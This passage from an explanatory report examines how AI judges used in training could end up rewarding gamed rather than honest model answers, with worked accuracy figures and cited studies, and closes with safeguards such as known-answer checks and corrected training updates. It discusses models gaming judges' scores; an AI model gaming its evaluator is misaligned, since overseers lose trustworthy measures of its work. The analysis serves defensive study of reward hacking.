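These judges reverse incentives because they are flawed or were asked the wrong question. In Penn's model, by contrast, the designer discourages compliance because doing so makes agents easier to classify. An AI judge could learn to discourage compliance for this reason only if its developers optimized it for accuracy and gave it credit for changes in the behavior of the model it judges.

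Developers who train a judge together with a model may still treat the model's answers as given. They do so if they collect its latest answers, label them and fit the judge to those labels. This is the retraining described earlier, which never leads to a rule that rewards low scores as long as higher scores are always better evidence of honest work.

The reversal becomes possible if developers choose the judge by its accuracy after the model has adapted. They might try several sets of instructions for the judge, train a copy of the model with each, and keep the judge that most accurately classifies the answers of the copy trained with it. They could also adjust the judge automatically, using an estimate of how its scores will change the model.

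If such a judge's error rates stay the same, its accuracy rises when more of the runs are the kind it recognizes better, whether honest or gamed. Mohammadi's small judge passed none of the correct runs and flagged 99% of the faulty ones. It was 74% accurate when three quarters of the runs were faulty, and would be 99% accurate if all of them were.

Without private costs, a judge that rewards honesty and one that rewards gaming can be equally accurate. In the running example, suppose that training continues until the model always does whatever the judge rewards more. A judge that rewards scores above −2 makes every answer honest and then passes 99.87% of them. A judge that rewards scores below −3 makes every answer gamed and then refuses 99.87% of them, so both are 99.87% accurate. The reward gaps between honest and gamed answers are only 0.021 and −0.0013, so real training would probably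 end long before either result.

The theory implies that the reversal could happen with AI judges, but none of the studies described here trained a judge in this way, so they don't demonstrate it. Rad and colleagues mention that a judge's error rates may drift as the judge and the model change together, but they don't model how the judge learns.

Developers can guard against this problem with little extra work, because measuring a judge's accuracy already requires some answers whose true quality is known. They can use the same answers to measure how often the trained model is honest, and can compare the judge's verdicts on matched pairs of honest and gamed work, as Mohammadi did. Testing judges on a fixed set of answers would also prevent a judge from scoring better because it changed the model, but it would miss flaws that only training exposes.

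Known answers can also correct the training itself. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies cases where the judge's reward rises while the share of correct answers falls. It tests a correction that checks whether some of the model's answers are correct and uses the results to adjust the training updates. In an experiment with a language model, this reversed the decline.
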